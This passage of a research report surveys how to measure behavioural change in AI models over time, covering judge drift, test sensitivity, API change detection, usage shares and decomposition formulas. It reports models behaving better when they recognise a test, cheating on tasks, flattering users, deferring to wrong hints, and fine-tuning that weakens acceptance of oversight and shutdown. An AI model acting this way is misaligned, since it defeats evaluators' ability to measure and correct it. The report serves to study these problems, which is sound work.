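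The correction removes anything that affects all the models equally, including harder prompts or a redesigned page, so its success does not prove that voters became stricter. It would also remove a real deterioration that all the models shared, so the reference models need to be fixed, preferably with downloaded weights and unchanged settings. A company that wants to know whether people are satisfied today should also keep the uncorrected figure, because higher expectations affect satisfaction.

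More recent Arena figures show why the two measures can differ. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026), Arena's Peter Gostev reported that "both are bad" votes in comparisons between the 25 best models fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and then to about 9%. The models in this group kept changing, so the share of these votes could fall even if standards kept rising. The fall suggests that the models improved faster than standards rose.

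Arena's rankings use relative votes, but changes to the test can affect those too. The site sets the scale by fixing the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. In May 2025 it launched a new interface that let visitors continue a conversation with two new models after voting. Including votes from these longer conversations lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fixing one model's score can't correct for a change that helps some models and hurts others.

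Human standards can also become more lenient. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each participant also rated the same human-written idea both times, and its average score rose by 0.44 on a 0-to-10 scale.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their AI system to match the first ratings. Its ideas then seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared once the team subtracted the change in the repeated idea's score. That change was within the margin of error (−0.12 to 1.01), so the system may still have improved. Without the repeated idea, though, the team could have mistaken more generous ratings for progress.

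### When the judge is a language model

Many tests now use a language model as the judge, including the studies of delusional conversations described above. A fixed model with fixed settings won't become stricter over the years, but switching to a new version can suddenly change how strict the judging is. Even a change in how prompts are sorted can create a false trend. When LMArena replaced the model that labels its prompts, the share labelled "instruction following" dropped, largely because the new model applied the label more selectively.

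*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored every essay three times. The table compares an older and a newer version of five judges. For agreement with human scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
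|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

Newer versions were not consistently stricter. Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher, so the first change did not predict the second. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that new versions would shift severity but leave agreement unchanged. But agreement also changed in four of the five cases, though only slightly for Opus.

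A simple correlation with human scores would miss most of these shifts because it doesn't change when every score rises or falls by the same amount. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges, even though their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see scores fall by 133 points on essays that had not changed. In simulations, Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 human-scored essays, which usually brought this false decline to within 13 points of zero. Individual scores stayed unreliable, and across the judges, correcting the average reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160.

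The judges ran on Amazon's servers, so the shifts could reflect changes in hosting as well as in the models. Sonnet 4 also became unavailable partway through the study, which is a good reason not to rely on a hosted model as a permanent judge.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided both problems by using published weights. They had three pairs of judges score research proposals, and each new version changed the scores in a different way:

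- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6.** The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Subtracting a constant can correct most of such a shift in the average.
- **Gemma 3 to 4.** The new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction works.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2.** The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments still addressed each proposal individually. Those scores contain almost no information to correct.

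Ranking the proposals instead of using their scores did not solve the problem. Replacing the judge changed between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Some of that change would have happened anyway, because even the same version gave different scores when run twice, but the new version added between 12 and 35 percentage points. Ranking corrects for a judge that is uniformly stricter, but not for one that favors different proposals.

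Direct comparisons between two answers may be more reliable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that successive MiniMax models differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in how accurately they chose the better answer. Two judges with equal accuracy can still disagree about individual answers. The newest MiniMax model also changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, so testers should show each pair in both orders.

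### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

Kitagawa's formula doesn't separate changes in the judge from changes in the models. If stricter grading adds five points to every model's measured rate of flattery, those five points are counted as the effect of updates, even if no model has changed. If testers score each model only once, at its release, the stricter grading looks like a difference between releases. A comparison over time therefore needs a fixed judge, reference material that shows how much the judge's grading has changed, or relative judgments made by the same judge under the same conditions.

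*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for continuous monitoring in which the judge regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Those answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In simulations with 200 reference answers, the method detected the replacement of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

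A reference set that is too small can be misleading. With 50 answers, rescored a quarter as often, Li detected the same replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When an artificial change made the judge much harsher, the small set usually revealed it too late, and the method attributed the change to the model under test in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

The order of the questions matters as well as their wording. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* reports that every chatbot's scores jumped when the same items were put in a different order. Apart from this order effect, a month's delay usually changed a judgment less than switching to another chatbot did. The main exception was Mistral, whose system changed mid-month.

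The safest way to test for flattery is to grade the saved answers with a model whose weights the testers hold themselves. If they have to replace that judge, the new one should regrade the old answers so that the same judge has scored both dates. Human raters can also give comparable scores if testers mix the saved answers with new ones and hide the dates. Raters can instead say which of two answers, one old and one new, is more flattering, but that won't show whether either is acceptable.

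## How small a change a behavioural test can detect

Even with a fixed judge, a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a small difference between two dates may be noise. A test that finds no change may have been too small to detect one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University measured how large a change must be for a behavioural test to detect it reliably.

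### Stems, pairs and the null test

Kaplan's test uses 60 questions, called stems, each about one tendency, such as whether the model would accept its operator shutting it down. Thirty stems concern self-interest (whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need), and thirty concern acceptance of human oversight. Each stem has six paraphrases to reduce the influence of any single wording. The test also includes 35 clearly harmful requests from a public benchmark, without paraphrases. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies every answer. The score is the percentage of acceptable answers, and hedged answers on self-interest or oversight don't count as acceptable.

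Kaplan compares two versions of a model by pairing their answers to the same question and averaging the differences. A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Paraphrases of one stem tend to get similar answers, so the 180 questions carry less information than 180 unrelated ones would. Kaplan therefore calculates margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole stems at random, not single questions.

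In the null test, each version answers every question twice, and Kaplan compares the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Both sets come from the same version, so any difference is noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, as expected by chance. Without a null test, a tester could easily mistake a 3-point difference between two months for a value change.

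The null test also helps identify the sources of noise. Scoring the same answers twice measures the judge's inconsistency, and subtracting this from the noise in the null test leaves the model's own randomness. In six comparisons on self-interest, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variation and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. The rest came from real differences between versions that varied from question to question. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a more consistent judge. More questions reduce only random error, so a judge that became stricter between two dates would still bias the comparison.

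### How many questions a test needs

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as one that the test would find 80% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many:

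stems needed = stems used × (smallest change detectable now ÷ smallest change wanted)²

The table applies this rule to Kaplan's results.

| Test | Smallest detectable change (points) | Questions or stems needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on (30 stems) | about 3 | fewer than 30 |
| Self-interest, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off (30 stems) | 6.5–8 | 50–80 |
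| Self-interest, Llama 3.1 8B (30 stems) | 8–11 | 80–140 |
| Harmful requests, either model (35 questions) | 11–23 | 170–760 |

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers vary little because about 95% of them are acceptable. But a model so close to 100% has almost no room to show an improvement.

Detecting a change in a rare behaviour takes a far larger sample. A tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Published rates of broad misbehaviour after harmful fine-tuning are often below 1%, which means that many reported changes in these rates are smaller than the tests could reliably detect.

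The same arithmetic applies to the cheating rates that Ozer and colleagues found in successive Claude models. If each version's 60 attempts were independent, two versions with rates near 75% would have to differ by at least about 22 points for the test to detect the difference reliably. The fall from 80% in Sonnet 5 to zero in Sonnet 5.5 is far larger, but the difference between Sonnet 4.5 (77%) and Sonnet 4.6 (73%) could easily be noise.

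When a comparison finds no significant change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed. This bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. In one comparison, the score fell by 4.7 points, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. The fall was not significant, but the bound is 9.2 points, so the result is poor evidence of stability. In another, the score fell by 1.2 points with a bound of 2.9, which is good evidence that little had changed.

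### Harmful advice in known doses

To check that the test detects real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of subtly harmful answers between versions and kept the questions and the amount of training the same.

Kaplan compared these versions with one trained only on correct advice, because any fine-tuning can change a model. Training on correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the original models. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, so they need repeating, but they suggest that a provider could weaken a model's refusals with an update that contains nothing harmful.

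A single overall score can miss large changes in individual tendencies. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies with 47 stems, Qwen's overall score was only 2.6 points lower after wholly harmful training, well within the margin of error. But its self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16.

Picking the two largest falls from seven tends to exaggerate them, so Kaplan wrote new stems for both tendencies and tested again. With reasoning on, self-interest fell by 12 points (interval 8 to 17). Oversight fell by less than 3 points, which could have been noise. A real change had not shown up in the overall score, but it was smaller than the first breakdown suggested.

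The next table shows how far the self-interest score fell as the harmful share of the training data rose, compared with the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

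With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until harmful examples made up 90% of the data, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Medical answers followed the same pattern. After training on only harmful data, Qwen gave harmful answers to 54% of new medical questions with reasoning off, but only 7% with reasoning on.

Measurements of Qwen's internal activity also moved steadily with the dose, which supports the conclusion that training had changed the model well before its reasoned answers showed it. But such measurements can't replace a behavioural test, because training on correct advice moved the measure of power-seeking without making the model's answers on self-interest worse. That shift was about twice as large as the further shift caused by the harmful content.

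Kaplan offers two main explanations for the effect of reasoning. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed direct answers more than reasoned ones. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to influence the answer again. He could test the first explanation by fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning, but has not yet done so.

### When a setting looks like a value

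If a tester records only scores, a change in reasoning settings can look like a change in values, even in a model with no harmful training. Kaplan limited how many tokens the correct-advice version of Qwen could use for reasoning. The model gave acceptable answers to 96.7% of the self-interest questions with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, 93.9% with up to 256, and 84.4% with none. Switching reasoning off lowered the score by 12 points, about as much as wholly harmful training did with reasoning on.

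A small amount of reasoning produced most of the effect. For the version with 75% harmful training data, the gap from the correct-advice version was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with up to 256 tokens of reasoning. If larger models behave similarly, shortening the thinking time, as OpenAI did in January 2026, may matter much less than switching reasoning off.

The remedy depends on whether the setting or the weights changed. A provider can restore an old setting immediately, but has to retrain the model or return to an earlier snapshot to undo a harmful change to the weights.

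### Cheaper tests for any change at all

Fine-tuning also made Qwen run out of tokens before answering. The original model almost never did, but the correct-advice version ran out at least once on 30% of the questions and the wholly harmful version on 40%. Counting unanswered questions would have detected the change without a judge, but would hardly have distinguished harmless from harmful training.

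Other researchers have developed cheap tests that likewise ask only whether the model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, for example from two dates. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the text matches, then calculate:

distance = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

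If the model hasn't changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the distance is close to zero. The researchers can find out how large a distance chance could produce by repeatedly mixing the two sets, splitting them at random and recalculating the distance.

In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark in the text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one provider, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

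The distance between a model's old and new answers does not show the direction of the change. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is my business plan good?" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so the average similarity within the old answers is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If an update makes the model less flattering and lowers the share of "yes" to 60%, the average similarity is 0.52 within the new answers and 0.56 between old and new, so the distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the update instead makes the model more flattering and raises the share to 100%, the distance is 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.80, which is also 0.08.

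*AgentProv* (2026) applies this all-or-nothing similarity to an AI agent's choice of tools. It can detect that the choices have changed, but someone has to examine the new choices to decide whether they are better or worse.

Tracking probabilities is far cheaper than comparing whole answers. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the highest of these. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" and request one token in reply. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because servers process requests in varying batches, so they average each token's log probability over many requests and compare the averages from two periods.

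This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which users are unlikely to notice. A prompt as short as "x" is enough because fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so training on one subject also slightly changes its answers on others. But the method needs output probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated GPT-4o snapshot. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text.

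When an API doesn't return probabilities, testers can repeat fixed prompts instead. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, set the model to always choose its most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. They look for the exceptions, prompts on which two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny fluctuations on the server decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

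They found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints by sending very short inputs three times each. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a changelog entry from Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

The table gives the researchers' estimates of the cost of testing one endpoint every hour for a year, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

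| Test | What it compares | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Samples of whole answers | $146 |
| Probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | $0.14 |
| Repeated near-tie prompts | First tokens | $2.20 |

None of these tests can distinguish new weights from new server software. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean a large practical effect. When Gao and colleagues compared distances with scores on a coding test, the distances explained only about 39% of the variation in how much the scores differed.

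The cheap tests can also miss changes that matter. A router or safety classifier that acts only on sensitive conversations may never respond to the letter "x", so a tester could find no change even though people in distress receive quite different answers. A positive result is a good reason to run a behavioural test, which may still be needed after a negative one.

### Models that recognise tests

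Kaplan's figures come from two small models that he fine-tuned, usually once per dose. They don't show how precisely his questions would measure a provider's update to a much larger model, so testers need to run a null test on each model they test. His questions also covered only conversations, while many models now work as agents with tools.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it behaves in ordinary use, and adding more questions won't fix this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how well leading models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is.

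Two language models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. But the self-interest stems that looked most like tests showed shifts about as large as the others, so recognising a test probably doesn't explain his results. This is somewhat reassuring about two small models, but the evidence doesn't extend to the leading ones.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that recognising a test affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

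This trend can make successive releases seem to improve when they haven't. Suppose two releases both cheat on 20% of tasks in ordinary use and never cheat when they recognise a test. If the older release recognises 30% of tests and the newer one 45%, their measured cheating rates will be 14% and 11%. The 3-point difference comes entirely from better recognition, and a larger test would make the false improvement look more certain.

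An informal experiment suggests that the effect can be much larger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model's rate was therefore 23 points lower than the older model's without the line and 46 points lower with it. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial task.

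A model's recognition that it is being tested can also leave gaps in a series of results. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said it was being tested, so the company did not trust its answers to represent its behaviour in a real situation. Anyone comparing releases on those scenarios has no usable figure for Haiku 4.5.

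The bias is probably more serious for replacements than for small updates. Two versions of one model may recognise a test about equally often, and much of the effect then cancels out in a paired comparison. A new release is more likely to differ from its predecessor in how often it recognises a test. Running both releases with and without a statement that they are being tested, as in the Fable comparison, roughly shows how much of the difference between them depends on recognition.

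## Usage shares: how quickly new models displace old ones

How much a new model changes what people encounter depends on how differently it behaves from the old one, how many people switch to it, and how soon. Testing the two models measures only the first. Companies rarely publish figures on switching, though OpenAI did state that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Other public sources each cover only part of the market.

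### Shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models from many companies, so its records show which models people choose when all are available in one place. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers work at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. They had no access to prompts or answers, so they could measure how much each model was used but not how it behaved.

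Chinese models with published weights rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of all open-model tokens at the start of the period, but by the end no open model had more than a quarter.

Usage shares also vary by task. In role-play, closed models fell from about 70% of tokens in May 2025 to 42% in the autumn, while open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the usage of Anthropic's models, while role-play and casual chat often made up over two thirds of DeepSeek's. For a study of how chatbots treat lonely users, share of conversation is therefore a better weight than share of all tokens, which would give too much weight to models used mainly for coding.

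Counting tokens exaggerates the importance of coding. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests often contain more than 20,000 input tokens, over three times the average. If one request in ten goes to a coding model and uses 20,000 tokens, and the other nine go to a chat model and use 2,000 each, the coding model has 53% of the tokens but 10% of the requests.

Aubakirova and colleagues also measured how long people stay with a model. Their cohorts are users who started with a model in the same month, not release cohorts. About 40% of users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Later starters were much less likely to stay. GPT-4o mini kept many of its users from July 2024, its launch month, but few from any later month. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no cohort that stayed. Some DeepSeek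 users left and came back.

The researchers suggest that users stay with the first model that solves their problem because they build their software around it. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and people who try a model in its first month may differ from later users in other ways. The 40% also counts users without measuring how much they use the model, so someone who sent a million requests in May and one in October would still count as retained.

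OpenRouter's data leave out most of the public, including people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the companies' own apps, businesses that buy access directly, and anyone who runs a model on their own hardware. OpenRouter serves millions of people, while ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025. OpenRouter's customers also choose their models, whereas OpenAI moves most ChatGPT users to new ones, so the data can show how fast people replace a model by choice but not how fast a company replaces it for them.

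### What a new release displaces

A new model can take users from its predecessor, from rivals, or from neither. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined this using OpenRouter's published daily token counts for each model from 11 January to 11 April 2025.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. Its use rose rapidly and levelled off within a few weeks, while use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did not change noticeably, so Fradkin concludes that the new model mainly replaced its predecessor. Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook all the models in the comparison, but their use did not fall when it was released. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious loss elsewhere, although Google initially offered it free with a limit on requests. Fradkin interprets both Gemini releases as expanding the market.

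These are case studies, so another event in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could have affected the results. Fradkin plotted only a handful of likely competitors, so small losses spread over many other models would not have shown up. The data leave out the companies' own apps, and some popular coding tools, such as Cursor, do not appear to use OpenRouter.

An expanding market complicates the split between updates and replacement. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day in those three months. A model that stayed at 10 billion tokens a day would have fallen from a 20% share to 4%. The formula counts this fall as replacement because the average answer on OpenRouter now comes from a different mix of models, even if nobody abandoned the old model and existing users saw no change in behaviour.

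### Shorter lives in science

Scientists replace models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers do, but they have also been speeding up. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Ana Trišović of MIT traces 62 models through 108,514 papers that cite them. A language model classified the citations, and 22,504 papers counted as having used a model in their methods, which excludes background mentions and help with writing.

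Trišović fitted a curve to the yearly number of papers using each model. A model's time to peak is its age when the curve is highest, and its lifespan is how long the curve stays at or above half that height. Among the 57 models whose use had visibly risen and fallen, being released one year later was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have less than half the earlier model's lifespan (0.77³ ≈ 0.46). The average curve peaked after 4.0 years for models released in 2019 and after 2.0 years for those released in 2022.

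A model's release year predicted its lifespan better than its size, its design or whether its weights were public. The estimates hardly changed when Trišović kept only one model from each family, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The 23% estimate may be too steep because Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, and among recent releases these are the most likely to last. Requiring a longer period of observation weakened the estimate for time to peak only modestly, so time to peak probably did shorten.

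The study covers only scientists, mostly those who publish open-access papers in English. It also misses researchers who use a model without citing it, which may become more common once a model is standard. These lifespans cannot be converted into usage shares because each is measured relative to the model's own peak. A very popular model at 40% of its peak may still have more users than a minor one at its peak.

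### Old models on exposed servers

After a company retires a model from its own servers, people who have downloaded the weights can still run it. Many people run downloaded weights with Ollama, a free program with no built-in password check, and some common ways of installing it leave the computer open to anyone on the internet. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for these exposed servers every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026 and recorded which models each one had installed.

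The number of exposed servers grew from 10,473 to 16,059. Old models remained as new ones appeared. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was on at least one server on 360 of the 362 days with data. The servers changed constantly, and half of all addresses responded on five days or fewer. Old models therefore persisted partly because people kept installing them on new servers.

The study also has an example of replacement that looks like updating. After Ollama fixed a security flaw in 2025, the share of servers running older versions fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. Xu and colleagues followed individual addresses for five such flaws and found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of those with an unfixed version had upgraded by the end of the study. Most of the improvement came from old addresses disappearing and new ones arriving with newer software. The researchers identified servers by address,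 so they would have missed any server that was upgraded and also changed address, and the true rate of upgrading may be somewhat higher.

Xu and colleagues counted installed models, not their use, and an old model may sit unused on a disk for months. They also could not see servers behind firewalls or passwords, or those running other programs. Owners who protect their servers probably maintain them better, so the results may exaggerate how long old models stay on private machines. Downloaded weights let people keep using an old model, but in science, public weights made little difference to how long people did so.

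### Accounting for models that enter or leave

Kitagawa's formula requires a rate for every model on both dates, but models that entered or left the market between those dates have only one. Economists have the same problem with firms that open and close. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan dealt with it by splitting an industry's productivity growth into five parts, and the same split works for AI models.

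As in Kitagawa's formula, s is a model's usage share, b its rate and B the overall rate, on dates 0 and 1. The models present on both dates are the stayers. The five parts are:

stayers' changes in rate = Σ s₀ × (b₁ − b₀)

stayers' changes in share = Σ (s₁ − s₀) × (b₀ − B₀)

product of the two changes = Σ (s₁ − s₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

entrants = Σ s₁ × (b₁ − B₀)

leavers = −Σ s₀ × (b₀ − B₀)

In an invented example, Model A has 70% of use and flatters in 40% of answers, then leaves the market. Model C grows from 30% to 40% of use, and an update raises its flattery rate from 20% to 25%. Model E enters with 60% of use and a flattery rate of 10%. The overall rate falls from 34% to 16%.

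| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| C's change in rate | 0.30 × (25 − 20) | +1.5 |
| C's change in share | 0.10 × (20 − 34) | −1.4 |
| Product of C's two changes | 0.10 × (25 − 20) | +0.5 |
| E enters | 0.60 × (10 − 34) | −14.4 |
| A leaves | −0.70 × (40 − 34) | −4.2 |
| Total | 16 − 34 | −18.0 |

Replacement accounts for the whole improvement. The only model that stayed in service became worse.

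The formulas subtract the starting average, B₀, from each rate. Otherwise, E's arrival would count as a 6-point increase in flattery (0.60 × 10), even though E is the least flattering model. Subtracting the same number from every rate does not change the total, because the gains and losses in share cancel out.

The choice of benchmark affects the individual contributions. Replacing B₀ with 25%, the average of the two overall rates, gives −9.0 points for E's entry and −10.5 for A's exit. Together they still account for slightly more than the whole fall, but A's exit is now the larger contribution, whereas E's entry was larger under B₀. The numbers therefore support the claim that turnover reduced flattery, but not that E's arrival did more than A's departure.

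### The Price equation

George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory, published a related formula in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For AI models, let w be a model's growth in share, s₁/s₀, and let Δb be its change in rate. The Price equation is then:

change in B = Cov(w, b₀) + E(w × Δb)

Both the covariance (Cov) and the average (E) weight each model by its starting share. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if models with higher rates gain share. The average is the transmission term, which measures the change in rate between each parent and its descendants. For a model that stays in service, this is its own change in rate.

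In terms of usage shares, selection is Σ (s₁ − s₀) × b₀ and transmission is Σ s₁ × (b₁ − b₀). Their sum is Σ s₁b₁ − Σ s₀b₀, which is the total change, so the equation holds for any data.

The equation requires everything present on the second date to have a parent on the first. If the unit is the snapshot, model E has no parent, and its entry has to be added separately. If the unit is the lineage, E can count as A's descendant. The choice transforms the results for the example above:

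| Unit | Selection, including entry and exit | Transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | −20 | +2 |
| Lineages, with E descended from A | −2 | −16 |
| Lineages, with E descended from C | −14 | −4 |

Treating E as the descendant of A moves 18 points from selection to transmission. This figure is E's share of use times the difference between successor and predecessor, 0.60 × (10 − 40), and it equals the total change only by coincidence. Although users meet the same behaviour either way, transmission makes flattery worse when snapshots are counted separately and accounts for most of the improvement when A and E are counted as one lineage.

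Lineages suit cases such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, where most of the movement was within one product line. They are useful for judging whether a company's successive models are improving. But transmission then includes both updates and the replacement of one model by its successor, so it can't separate the two. Parentage can also be unclear, because one new model may replace several old ones or learn from the answers of another company's model. The last two rows of the table show how much the results depend on the choice of parent.

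### Traits that spread without being chosen

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to the training of a single model. The population is the set of possible answers, and training gives some of them a larger share of the probability. A flattering answer is still flattering after the model changes, so the transmission term is zero and all of the change comes from selection.

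In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right in 75% or 90% of the training problems, two of the three models trained under each condition followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Deference spread under these conditions because it tended to accompany correct answers. When the hints were right in 25% of problems or fewer, the models did not learn to follow them. The selection term tracked the measured change closely, and the final difference averaged less than 0.016.

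The same thing could happen among whole models. If people choose a model because it writes good code, its flattery or political slant also becomes more common, even if nobody wanted it. A positive selection term for flattery would therefore not show that users like flattery. Soubki and colleagues also stress that the equation accounts for past changes and cannot forecast future ones without further assumptions.

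### Selection by tests

Tests can also determine which models survive, if companies build on the versions that score best. Eicher (2026) explored this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using simulated populations rather than real language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", each with two numbers, one for how good it looks in a test and one for how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores have more descendants, which inherit their beliefs, with random mutations in some versions of the simulation.

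The share of deceptive beliefs depends most on the correlation between looking good and doing good. In the simplest version, the share rises from a quarter to about 35% if there is no correlation, and is zero if the correlation is perfect. Selecting more strongly for test scores makes the population settle faster but has little effect on where it ends up.

In another version, Eicher draws 10% of the initial beliefs from a deceptive cluster and finds that deceptive beliefs make up 32% of the final population. This comparison probably exaggerates the rise, because the final figure counts every belief that looks good and does harm, and some beliefs from the other clusters would have fit that description at the start.

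Eicher then tries several ways to improve the tests. Making them better at detecting real value reduces the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowers test scores. Adding only new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs slightly reduces the models' real value. Combining both changes with mutation works best, lowering the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising real value. Eicher concludes that this version also improved test scores significantly, but the paper's results show no significant change.

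These simulations illustrate a risk but don't estimate its size. Both the rule that high scores produce more descendants and the initial supply of deceptive beliefs are assumptions. However, companies do select models in a similar way. OpenAI chose the sycophantic April 2025 version of GPT-4o from several candidates partly because it did best in A/B tests, which favored models that users liked.

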